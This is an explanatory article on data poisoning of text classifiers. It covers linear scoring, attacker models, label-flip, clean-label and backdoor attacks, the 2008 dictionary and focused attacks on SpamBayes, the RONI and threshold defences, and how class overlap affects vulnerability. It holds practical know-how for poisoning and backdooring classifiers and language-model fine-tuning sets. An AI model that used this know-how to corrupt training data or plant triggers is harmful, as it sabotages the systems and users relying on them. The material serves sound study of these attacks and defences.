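# Data poisoning attacks on text classifiers: how impact depends on cost

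## What does it mean to poison a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might mark an e-mail as spam or legitimate, or a film review as favourable or unfavourable. Programmers usually build one by collecting texts that people have labelled and running a learning algorithm that finds rules to fit those labels. Anyone who can add texts to the collection or change its labels therefore has some influence over the rules.

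Data poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence to make the classifier go wrong, and a poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered for this purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, including one on the open-source filter SpamBayes. An attacker who could write most of the training data could teach a classifier anything, so the practical question is how much damage a small number of examples can do. That depends on how the classifier learns.

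### From a review to a score

The simplest way to give a text to a learning algorithm is as a bag of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as an unordered set of words that keeps each word's frequency and ignores its position. For example, the bag for the review "Great cast but a dull, dull plot" holds "dull" twice and five other words once each.

A linear classifier gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, positive if the word is evidence for one class and negative if it is evidence for the other. It multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. With some invented weights, the review comes out like this:

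| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| cast | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| but | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| a | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| dull | 2 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| plot | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (bias) | | | +0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.3** |

A negative score means "unfavourable". If the classifier had recorded only whether each word appears, "dull" would have counted once and the score would have been +0.2, a narrow "favourable". Jurafsky and Martin note that presence often works better than frequency for judging sentiment, so many systems cap the counts at one. The cap also means that an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word fifty times. With or without the cap, the representation discards word order, so a poisoned example does not have to be a sentence that anyone would write.

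Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which compute their own features from the text. Many of them still end in something similar to a linear classifier. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes the usual model as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. The mathematics is clearest in the linear case, and much of it also applies to neural networks.

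### How the weights come about

Training means choosing the weights that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible over all the training examples. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the score moves in the wrong direction. Write the correct label as y, equal to +1 or −1, and the score as s. Two losses are common:

- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys). It is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and beyond that point it grows in a straight line.
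- The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). It has nearly the same shape with the corner smoothed off, and it never quite reaches zero.

If the review above is labelled "unfavourable", its hinge loss is 0 and its logistic loss is about 0.24. If someone has labelled it "favourable", the losses are 2.3 and about 1.54, and training will shift the weights to reduce them.

How far the falsely labelled review shifts each weight depends on the slope of the logistic loss. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show that the slope for a single weight is the classifier's error on the example (predicted probability minus label, where the label is 0 or 1) times the word's count. The classifier gave the review a 21% probability of being favourable, so with the false label of 1 the error is 0.21 − 1 = −0.79. Training on the review therefore raises the weight of "great" in proportion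 to 0.79, and raises the weight of "dull", which appears twice, by twice as much. It doesn't change the weights of words that aren't in the review.

Clean examples can also move a classifier's weights in the wrong direction. Jurafsky and Martin work through a training step in which a favourable review containing two negative words raises the weight on negative words from 0 to 0.1. They expect later examples to correct this. Poisoning works by adding examples whose combined effect on the weights is larger than clean examples can cancel, which is easier for words that clean examples seldom contain.

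Regularisation limits how large a word's weight can grow. A word that occurs in only one class predicts that class perfectly within the training set, so training without regularisation would give it a very large weight. To prevent this, the designer adds a penalty to the loss, usually a constant times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights smaller but makes the classifier fit the training data slightly less well.

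### Where the training text comes from

The owner of a classifier seldom writes the training texts and often does not label them either. Spam filters learn from mail that strangers sent. Sentiment classifiers learn from product reviews, and moderation systems learn from comments that users have reported, with the report serving as the label. Companies also pay annotators to label text, and malicious labels can look like careless mistakes. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, add web scraping, open datasets and third-party data vendors to these sources, and point out that there is too much data for anyone to realistically inspect every sample. Attackers can also poison fine-tuning sets, the smaller collections that developers use to adapt an existing language model to a task.

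Getting in can be easy. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) observes that a small number of Reddit accounts is enough to inject data into models that train on the site's posts. (What access costs in money varies a lot by route.)

These routes differ in what the attacker controls. Someone who sends an e-mail chooses the text, but the recipient or a filter labels it as spam or not. A paid annotator chooses the label but not the text. A product reviewer usually chooses both, since the star rating serves as the label. Poisoning with wrong labels is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, every inserted text has a label that a human reader would accept. NIST considers the clean-label setting more realistic, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

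Routine data cleaning probably gives a classifier's owner very little protection against poisoning, since its filters are meant to remove low-quality text rather than attacks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published sets of poison text, and a clean counterpart of each, through the filters that developers use to curate web text. The share of text that survived differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions. One of the sets consisted of reviews with a rare word planted in them as a hidden signal. In three standard text pipelines, these reviews survived at the same rate as the clean ones. When individual filters were applied in sequence, the poisoned reviews' survival rate was 3.4 points lower, entirely because of a filter that discards text to which a language model assigns low probability. The published pipelines do not include that filter.

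### Poisoning as a game

Most of the quantitative work describes poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the game starts with n clean examples drawn at random from the true distribution of texts. The attacker looks at them and adds εn poisoned examples. The defender trains a classifier on the combined set without knowing which examples are poisoned. The defender is scored by the classifier's loss on new, clean text, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible.

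The number ε is the poison share: poisoned examples divided by clean ones. With 10,000 honest reviews and ε = 0.03, the attacker gets to write 300. The share has a direct meaning in the training objective. Divide the total loss by n, and what the defender minimises is

average loss on clean examples + ε × average loss on poisoned examples

The training objective also includes the regularisation penalty. ε is the weight of the attacker's examples relative to everyone else's. A small ε can still matter if the poisoned examples have very large losses, because reducing those losses during training then makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on honest text.

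How large those losses can get depends on what the attacker may submit. Steinhardt and colleagues note that, with no restrictions, a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. This follows from the formula for the pull on a weight, since a text that repeats one word a million times pulls on that word's weight a million times as hard as a text that uses it once. Real systems impose restrictions. Counts are whole numbers and cannot be negative, a form may limit the length of a review, and a filter may discard anything that looks odd. The allowed set is all the examples, text and label together, that could enter training under these rules. Steinhardt and colleagues call it the feasible set, and one of their examples is a rule that admits only documents made up of words from an approved list. Some filters use the training data itself to set the threshold for what is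 odd, so the poisoned examples can also change the boundaries of the allowed set.

In this game, the attacker can add examples but cannot change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that systems constantly collect new data, whereas an attacker would have to break in to change stored data. The restriction fits reviews and e-mail well, but it fits a dishonest annotator less well, because the annotator spoils examples that would otherwise have been good.

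### What the attacker knows

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defender's algorithm and the clean training data. They concede that this may seem generous, but point out that security engineers have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system anyway. NIST calls attacks with this much knowledge white-box attacks and gives much the same rationale for studying them, adding that studying them shows a defender how a system holds up against the worst adversary. Black-box attackers can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know the type of model and have similar data without having the training set itself.

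*Wild Patterns Reloaded* found that certain attacks work as expected only if the attacker knows the test samples, an assumption the original papers did not state. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) drops this assumption because owners often keep test data private, but it still assumes the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. It reports that attacks using only the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks.

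An attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute on similar data, design poisoned examples against it, and hope they also work on the real one. How much less effective the attack becomes is hard to estimate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many poisoning methods were less effective than claimed when the victim's architecture or training settings differed from those in the original experiment. Figures from experiments that assume full knowledge of the model are best read as what a capable, well-informed attacker can do at a given cost. A typical attacker would probably do worse. That gap should be smaller for crude attacks, such as mislabeling every text that mentions one product, because they require almost no knowledge of the model.

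### Kinds of attack

Attacks also differ in which mistakes they aim to cause. Suppose a forum uses a classifier to remove abusive comments.

An indiscriminate attack raises the classifier's error on ordinary comments in general, perhaps until the moderators stop using it. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack. Other authors call it an "availability attack" or "untargeted attack".

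A targeted attack changes how the classifier labels particular texts, or texts about one subject, without changing how it labels the rest. The attacker might want the forum to delete any comment that criticises a certain company. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* describes this aim using two distributions. The attacker wants the classifier to fail on the first and perform as before on the second, so that nobody notices.

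A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label to any text containing a particular word or pattern, called the trigger. If the classifier has learned to label texts containing a certain nonsense word "acceptable", the attacker can post any abuse and add that word. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the text being classified. Backdoors are similar to targeted attacks when the trigger is a normal phrase, such as a company's name, because honest users who write the phrase in their own comments activate the rule without the attacker's involvement.

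Unlike all of these, evasion leaves training alone and alters only the text that the classifier is about to judge, for instance by replacing a letter in an insult with a digit. The user has to disguise each new message. Poisoning changes the classifier, so the effect lasts until somebody retrains it on clean data, and it can affect people who have never heard of the attacker.

### Measuring impact and cost

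The usual measure of an indiscriminate attack's impact is added error, which is the error rate on clean test text after poisoning minus the rate without poisoning. For targeted attacks and backdoors, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or trigger-containing test texts that the classifier labels as the attacker intended.

A backdoor can work without lowering a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.7%; at 20%, it fell to 83.0%. They then tried a backdoor, stamping a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelling those as zeros. Accuracy on clean images stayed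 at 90.1%, and the model classified 98.6% of the test images with the square as zeros. The experiments used images rather than text, and random flipping is about the weakest indiscriminate attack, so the sizes of these effects should not be generalized. The results still suggest that an owner who checks only accuracy could miss a backdoor.

Added error is also a weak measure of damage when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain brand of pie. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Similarly, if one comment in 10,000 were abusive, an attack that made a moderation system miss all abuse would add only 0.01 percentage points of error. Recall, the share of the rare class that the classifier catches, is a better measure for such systems.

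Cost also has two main measures: the poison share ε and the poison count, which is the absolute number of poisoned examples. Within a single dataset, each determines the other, but a fixed count is a smaller share of a larger dataset. For example, 300 poisoned reviews are 3% of 10,000 clean ones and 0.003% of ten million. Published percentages need some care because they may be relative to the clean examples or to the whole dataset. Adding 3% to a clean set makes the poisoned examples 2.9% of the total, while Khan and Abusaqer altered 5% of their images in place, which is 5.3% of the number they left unaltered.

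Neither measure captures all the money, effort and risk an attack involves. Long documents take more effort to produce than short ones, so some researchers count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Labels may be harder to control than text. Accounts, annotation jobs and expired web domains cost money. The risk of detection also tends to rise with the size of the attack. NIST notes that routine performance monitoring usually reveals indiscriminate attacks because they do so much damage, and that filters catch backdoor examples better when these make up a relatively large part of the data. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to use fewer examples, even when more would be free.

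## How did poisoned e-mail disable a spam filter?

Spam filters that learn from a user's own mail spread quickly after 2002. *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002) reported that the new statistical filters routinely caught over 99% of spam with almost no false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam). They became known as Bayesian filters because they use Bayes' rule to turn word counts into a probability that a message is spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with unrelated words, and for several years the industry disagreed about whether this "Bayesian poisoning" worked.

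### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that opinions on poisoning tended to follow commercial interest. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said that it had little effect. Graham also thought it would fail, because the words that best identify legitimate mail, such as friends' names and job jargon, differ for each recipient, and a spammer has no way to learn them.

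Some of the confusion came from using one word for two kinds of attack. Graham-Cumming distinguishes attacks that try to get a spam message delivered from attacks that cause false positives by turning innocent words into evidence of spam. Most of the delivery attacks people tested were evasion rather than poisoning. Graham's argument also covers only evasion, not what happens once a filter has trained on the padded spam.

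The evidence on evasion was mixed. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified copies got through. In a 2004 test by Wittel and Wu, adding 50 common English words to a message got it past the open-source filter SpamBayes but not past another filter, CRM-114. The SpamBayes developer Meyer (2004) objected in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* that the base test message had only two header lines, which deprived the filter of much of its usual evidence.

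*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) reported the clearest early test of poisoning itself. The researchers took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, and added 100 words, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words, to the body of every spam message. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and from 94.5% to 84.5% in a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words. Given the size of the collection, the first drop means the filter went from rejecting roughly 87 legitimate messages to roughly 235.

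SpamAssassin's *Bayes Evasion Theory* (2004), a presentation from the developers of another open-source filter, cites this result as "an attack that does work". But the attack used a lot of poisoned mail. Stern and colleagues poisoned all 481 spam messages in a collection of 2,893, or about 17% of the total. They thought a real attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers, and that any spammer who dropped out would get more mail delivered than the rest, since the poisoned filter caught slightly more spam than before. Filters that had already trained on a lot of clean mail would also change slowly.

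Graham-Cumming tried a different and even less efficient form of poisoning. Each attack message had a real spam header and a body consisting of one random eight-letter string. The filter trained on all of them, and the many unique strings diluted its estimates for genuine spam words. Spam detection fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

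In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues cut the required number of messages to about a hundred in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Like Stern and colleagues, they targeted legitimate mail, but they put tens of thousands of words in each message.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes had over 700,000 downloads at the time, and the filter BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin used much the same algorithm. It splits each message, including the header, into tokens, which are mostly words. For each token, it counts how many training messages of each class contain it, and computes a raw score:

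P = a / (a + b)

Here a is the fraction of spam messages that contain the token, and b is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. A token that has appeared only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that has appeared only in spam scores 1.

A raw score based on one or two messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes smooths it by mixing in a prior guess:

f = (c·x + n·P) / (c + n)

In this formula, n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score assumed for a token with no history, and c is the weight given to x, measured in messages. With x = 0.5 and c = 1, a token that has appeared in only one message, which was spam, gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1. Once a token has appeared in a hundred messages, x has little effect on its score.

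To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. For k tokens, it computes

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. H is the probability that k scores drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1 would look at least as legitimate, taken together, as these ones do. It is close to 0 when the tokens point strongly towards legitimate mail. S is the same quantity with 1 − f in place of f, so it is close to 0 when the tokens point strongly towards spam. The message's score is

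I = (1 + H − S) / 2

By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a "spam" label, because the user then has to sort the unsure messages by hand.

### What 101 messages do to a word

Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any message body but not the headers. They also assume that attack messages are always labeled as spam in training, so the attacker can't teach the filter that spam is legitimate. The second restriction makes this what is now called a clean-label attack, which is hard to stop by checking labels. The messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so a careful user who labels everything by hand will correctly label them as spam.

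Suppose that a filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and that an attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing both of the words below. (The counts are invented.)

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score before | Raw score after | Attack messages needed for 0.5 | Attack messages needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | about 198 | about 2,800 |
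| Rare | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 | about 5 | about 46 |

The attack raises the number of spam messages containing the common word from 10 to 111, out of a new total of 5,101. The fraction a is then 0.022, compared with 0.04 for legitimate mail, which gives a score of 0.35, so the word is still weak evidence that a message is legitimate. The number of spam messages containing the rare word rises from 0 to 101, so a is 0.020 while b is only 0.001, and the word becomes strong evidence of spam.

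Rare words are the cheapest to move because the attacker is competing only with the honest messages that contain the same word. Five attack messages are enough to neutralise a word that five legitimate messages have used. Smoothing does little to prevent this. With x = 0.5 and c = 1, the rare word's score starts at 0.08 instead of 0 and still ends at 0.95. (Rare triggers are cheap in later models for a similar reason.)

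A short legitimate message might have four scored tokens, two like the common word and two like the rare one. With the smoothed scores, the attack raises the combined score of the whole message from 0.003, which is clearly legitimate, to 0.86, which is nearly spam. If the message has a third rare word, its score after the attack is 0.94, and SpamBayes labels it spam.

Moving only the rare word in the table would achieve almost nothing, because it appears in one legitimate message in a thousand. But most messages contain a few rare words, so an attacker who moves all the rare words at once can affect most mail.

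### The dictionary attack

Nothing in the scoring discourages the attacker from doing this. Nelson and colleagues observe that adding a word to an attack message does not interfere with the scores of the other words in it, and that raising any token's score can only raise a message's score or leave it unchanged. More words are therefore always better, and the optimal attack message contains every token that could ever appear in the victim's mail. (The words that the attacker leaves out become slightly more innocent, because there is now more spam without them. In the example above, the common word's score would slip from 0.048 to 0.047.)

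No one can write a message with every possible token, but a dictionary comes reasonably close. Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists, the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated the optimal attack for comparison. The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the e-mail archive of the energy company Enron with spam added. They trained the filter on sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on messages held out of training.

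When 101 attack messages using the Usenet word list made up about 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings found in e-mail. The optimal attack quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues judge that at 1%, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on, whichever word list the attacker used. The attacks had little effect on how SpamBayes classified actual spam, but users who turn the filter off see all of that spam.

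The result applies most directly to filters that rely entirely on this kind of learning. The same attack would probably do less harm to SpamAssassin, which uses its learned score as only one part of a broader strategy. Spammers also seem to have been slow to adopt the attack. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer and co-author of the 2004 experiment, responded to the new results in *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. Mason found the attack very similar to the earlier one and had not seen spammers use it in the four years between. Large mail services did later face attempts to skew their filters.

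### Messages or tokens?

Mason also asked how big the messages had to be. The main weakness of the 1% figure is that it doesn't account for message size, an issue Nelson and colleagues raise themselves. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original set, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many.

These ratios imply that an ordinary message in the collection had about 287 tokens, so one Usenet attack message was as long as some 300 ordinary ones. With 101 attack messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker had then written about 1% of the messages but roughly 76% of the tokens. The attack is therefore very easy if the main limit is how many messages the attacker can get into the training set, but much harder if the limit is the amount of text.

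Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter trains on per message. Suppose the limit is 287 tokens and the attacker still wants each of the 90,000 words to appear in 101 messages. By a rough calculation, that would take almost 32,000 messages, about three times the size of the original training set. Each word would also appear in a much smaller fraction of the spam, so its score would rise less. In the earlier example, the rare word's raw score would end at 0.73 instead of 0.95, and the common word's at 0.07 instead of 0.35. The attack would still be possible, but it would need far more messages and have less effect.

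### The focused attack

A targeted attack aims to block one particular message. It does not need a dictionary, so the attack messages can be of normal length. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees, along with any standard phrases that a bid is likely to include. Once the filter has trained on these messages, the real bid looks like spam to the filter.

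Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a 5,000-message training set that was half spam. They simulated partial knowledge by giving the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each token in the target message. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each token, the label changed on 60% of the targets. (They give the 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance, SpamBayes misclassified 32% of the targets.

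An attacker can be effective with only partial knowledge of the tokens, because the spam scores of guessed tokens rise sharply while those of missed tokens fall only slightly.

The number of messages a focused attack needs is less certain. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a dissertation by one of the same researchers, reports much stronger results. With half of the target's tokens known and 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target nearly 100% of the time, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. Barreno gave the attacker a fixed fraction of each target's tokens instead of an independent chance at each one, which might explain part of the difference. Neither experiment supports a precise estimate, but it seems safe to conclude that a few hundred ordinary-sized messages can often block a message whose wording the attacker can partly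 predict.

### Two defences

Nelson and colleagues also tested two ways of protecting the filter. One, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message for harm before the filter trains on it. The defender randomly draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trains the filter with and without the message being tested, and compares the errors on the validation set. The defender does this for five random draws and discards the message if the average damage is too high.

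RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the test and did not wrongly reject any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each type of dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. That margin comes from a small experiment with very long attack messages. If an attacker split the dictionary into shorter messages, each would do less harm and some might get past RONI, though Nelson and colleagues did not test this. RONI also requires the defender to retrain a small filter several times for every candidate message.

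RONI could not distinguish the focused attack's messages from ordinary spam, because the attack targets a message that has not arrived yet and the validation set is unlikely to contain anything similar.

The dynamic threshold defence accepts the poisoned messages and adjusts the filter's thresholds instead. An attack that raises the scores of all mail might still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail, so new thresholds could separate them again. The defender trains a filter on half of the data and scores the other half. For any threshold t, the misplaced messages are the spam that scores below t and the legitimate mail that scores above it. The defender sets the lower threshold where spam makes up 5% of the misplaced messages, and the upper threshold where it makes up 95%. A variant with a narrower "unsure" band uses 10% and 90%.

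With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam during a dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also labelled almost all of the spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training set. A user would have had to search through nearly all of the spam to find the legitimate messages labelled "unsure", which is close to what the attacker wanted. The defence probably failed because the attack raises some scores more than others. Typical spam words already score near 1 and can't rise much, whereas the scores of rare words in legitimate mail can rise almost to 1, so the two kinds of mail end up with similar scores.

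## Why are overlapping classes cheaper to poison?

The dictionary attack ruined SpamBayes when attack emails made up 1% of the training mail, but some classifiers are hardly affected by three times that share. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They attacked linear classifiers on seven datasets at a poison share of 3%. The error rate rose by about 32 percentage points for a spam classifier and by 2.4 for one that tells handwritten 1s from 7s.

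The gap comes from the data rather than the choice of attack. Suya and colleagues tried four of the strongest published attacks, always with full knowledge for the attacker and no filter for the defender, and on any given dataset the four mostly did about equally well. They argue that a dataset is harder to poison if its classes lie far apart, if each class varies little, and if the attacker cannot place poisoned examples very far out.

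### Separation and spread

Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Suya and colleagues compute both using the weights that a classifier learns from clean data:

separation = | average of w·x in the positive class − average of w·x in the negative class |

spread = √(p₊ × variance of w·x in the positive class + p₋ × variance of w·x in the negative class)

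Here x is the list of word counts in a text, w is the list of word weights, and w·x is the score before adding the bias. The numbers p₊ and p₋ are the proportions of positive and negative examples.

Suppose that spam scores +2 on average and legitimate mail scores −1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each class. The separation is 3 and the spread is 1.5, so their ratio is 2. Only the ratio is comparable across datasets, because multiplying every weight and the bias by ten would multiply both the separation and the spread by ten without changing how any message is classified.

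If the scores in two equally common classes follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, the ratio also determines the lowest possible error rate. That rate is Φ(−ratio/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A ratio of 2 gives an error rate of 15.9%, and a ratio of 6 gives 0.13%.

### Shifting the boundary or reversing the classifier

Suya and colleagues prove their main theorem for a much simpler classifier than a spam filter. Each example is a single number x. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the positive class has the higher mean. The classifier computes the score wx + b, where w is +1 or −1, and training minimises the hinge loss. The attacker can add training examples with any value of x between −u and u and either label.

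The most damaging attack in this model uses at most two kinds of poisoned example: the number −u with a positive label and the number u with a negative label. It has one of two outcomes:

- **The boundary shifts.** The classifier still labels larger numbers positive, but it draws the line in the wrong place. Its error rate cannot exceed 50%.
- **The classifier reverses.** The weight changes from +1 to −1, so the classifier labels larger numbers negative. If its error rate was 10% before the attack, it is now 90%.

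Training picks whichever version has the lower total loss. Take class means of −m and +m and a standard deviation of 1, and let the attacker put half of the poison at each end. A normal classifier with its boundary at zero gets every poisoned example badly wrong, with a loss of 1 + u on each. A reversed classifier gets them all right, with a loss of zero, but it does much worse on clean data. Reversal therefore happens when

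ε(1 + u) ≥ f(1 + m) − f(1 − m), where f(t) = tΦ(t) + φ(t)

and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. The left side is the loss on poisoned examples that training avoids by reversing. The right side is the extra loss on clean examples, since f(1 + m) is the average clean loss of the reversed classifier and f(1 − m) is that of the normal one.

| | Means 2 apart (m = 1) | Means 6 apart (m = 3) |
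|---|---|---|
| Error without poison | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| Clean loss, normal classifier | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Clean loss, reversed classifier | 2.01 | 4.00 |
| Extra clean loss from reversing | 1.61 | 3.99 |
| Reach needed at ε = 3% | about 53 | about 132 |
| Share needed at u = 60 | about 2.6% | about 6.5% |
| Error after reversal | 84.1% | 99.9% |

An attacker with a share of 3% and a reach of 60 can therefore reverse the first classifier, raising its error from 15.9% to 84.1%. The same attacker can only shift the second classifier's boundary, raising its error to 0.32%.

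Share and reach are nearly interchangeable here, so an attacker with half the share needs about twice the reach. (For backdoors, though, an attacker with a hundredth of the share needs a trigger only ten times as strong in the linear model of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026).) Almost all clean examples in the first case lie within 5 of zero, so a defender who looked at the numbers would immediately spot poison with a reach of 53. Extreme scores are harder to notice in text, where many words can each contribute a little.

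### What overlap does not do

Overlap makes reversal cheaper, but it does not make every boundary shift more harmful. If the attacker's reach is too short for reversal, the best option is to put all the poison at one end. By the theorem's formula, a 3% share of poison then moves the boundary by 0.08 when the means are 2 apart, adding less than 0.1 percentage points of error, and by 0.50 when they are 6 apart, adding about 0.2 points.

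The overlapping classes resist the shift better because many of their examples are near the boundary. Half of them already have a positive hinge loss, compared with about 2% when the means are 6 apart, so even a small shift quickly adds to the clean loss. Suya and colleagues suggest that a high ratio of separation to spread should make shifts less harmful too. In this example, that holds for the final error rate (15.9% for the overlapping classes and 0.32% for the separated ones) but not for the added error.

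Spread also matters less than separation in this model. If the means stay 2 apart and the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the reach needed for reversal at a 3% share falls from about 53 to about 45. Moving the means from 6 apart to 2 apart saves the attacker far more. (For backdoors, spread can even be an obstacle. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove for one type of linear model that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction in which clean data vary least.)

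The theorem's least realistic assumption is probably the fixed size of the weight. Real training can shrink a weight towards zero, which reduces the loss on extreme poisoned examples without reversing the classifier. Suya and colleagues leave the theory of this case to future work, but the symmetric example is easy to work out. If the attacker again puts half of the poison at each end, the classifier reverses once εu exceeds m, half the distance between the means, because the poison has then pulled the average of the examples labelled positive below the average of those labelled negative. The spread does not affect this threshold. At a 3% share, the necessary reach is about 33 for means 2 apart and 100 for means 6 apart. Letting the weight vary therefore reduces the reach needed for reversal in both cases, and the overlapping classes remain the easier target.

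When the weight is free, greater reach also helps the attacker before the classifier reverses. Suya and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 training examples, putting all the poison at one end. As the reach grew, training produced smaller weights, which brought the scores of the clean classes closer together, so a slight shift in the boundary caused more errors. Once the reach was large enough, every simulated dataset became steadily more vulnerable. Among datasets with the same separation between classes, those with more spread lost more accuracy.

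### Seven real datasets

No theorem gives the exact damage from the best attack on real classifiers, which have many features. Suya and colleagues checked whether the ratio of separation to spread tracks the damage from the best attacks they could run. The table shows their results for linear support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and regularisation. They calculated the ratio twice, once using only the test examples that the clean classifier gets right and once using all test examples.

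| Dataset | Task | Base error (%) | Error increase at 3% poison (points) | Separation over spread, correct examples | Separation over spread, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | Handwritten digits | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 5.58 |
| MNIST 6–9 | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 6.70 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000, from census data | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 1.45 |
| MNIST 4–9 | Handwritten digits | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 3.71 |
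| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate e-mail | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Filtered Enron | The same, without borderline messages | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Classifiers lost the least accuracy on correct examples from the three datasets with the highest ratios, and by far the most on those from the two with the lowest. Logistic regression gave similar results, with error increases ranging from 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7 to 33.1 on Enron.

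The match is only rough, since Dogfish has a higher ratio than MNIST 4–9 but lost slightly more accuracy, probably because the attacker's reach is longer relative to the separation between the classes. The Dogfish figure is also hard to compare with the others because the attacks had access to the test data and, on this small dataset, overfitted to it. At a 3% poison share, the poisoned classifier's error was 31.8% on the test data but only 6.5% on the clean training data. Suya and colleagues reported a result that takes both sets into account, which makes Dogfish look much less vulnerable than the test error alone would.

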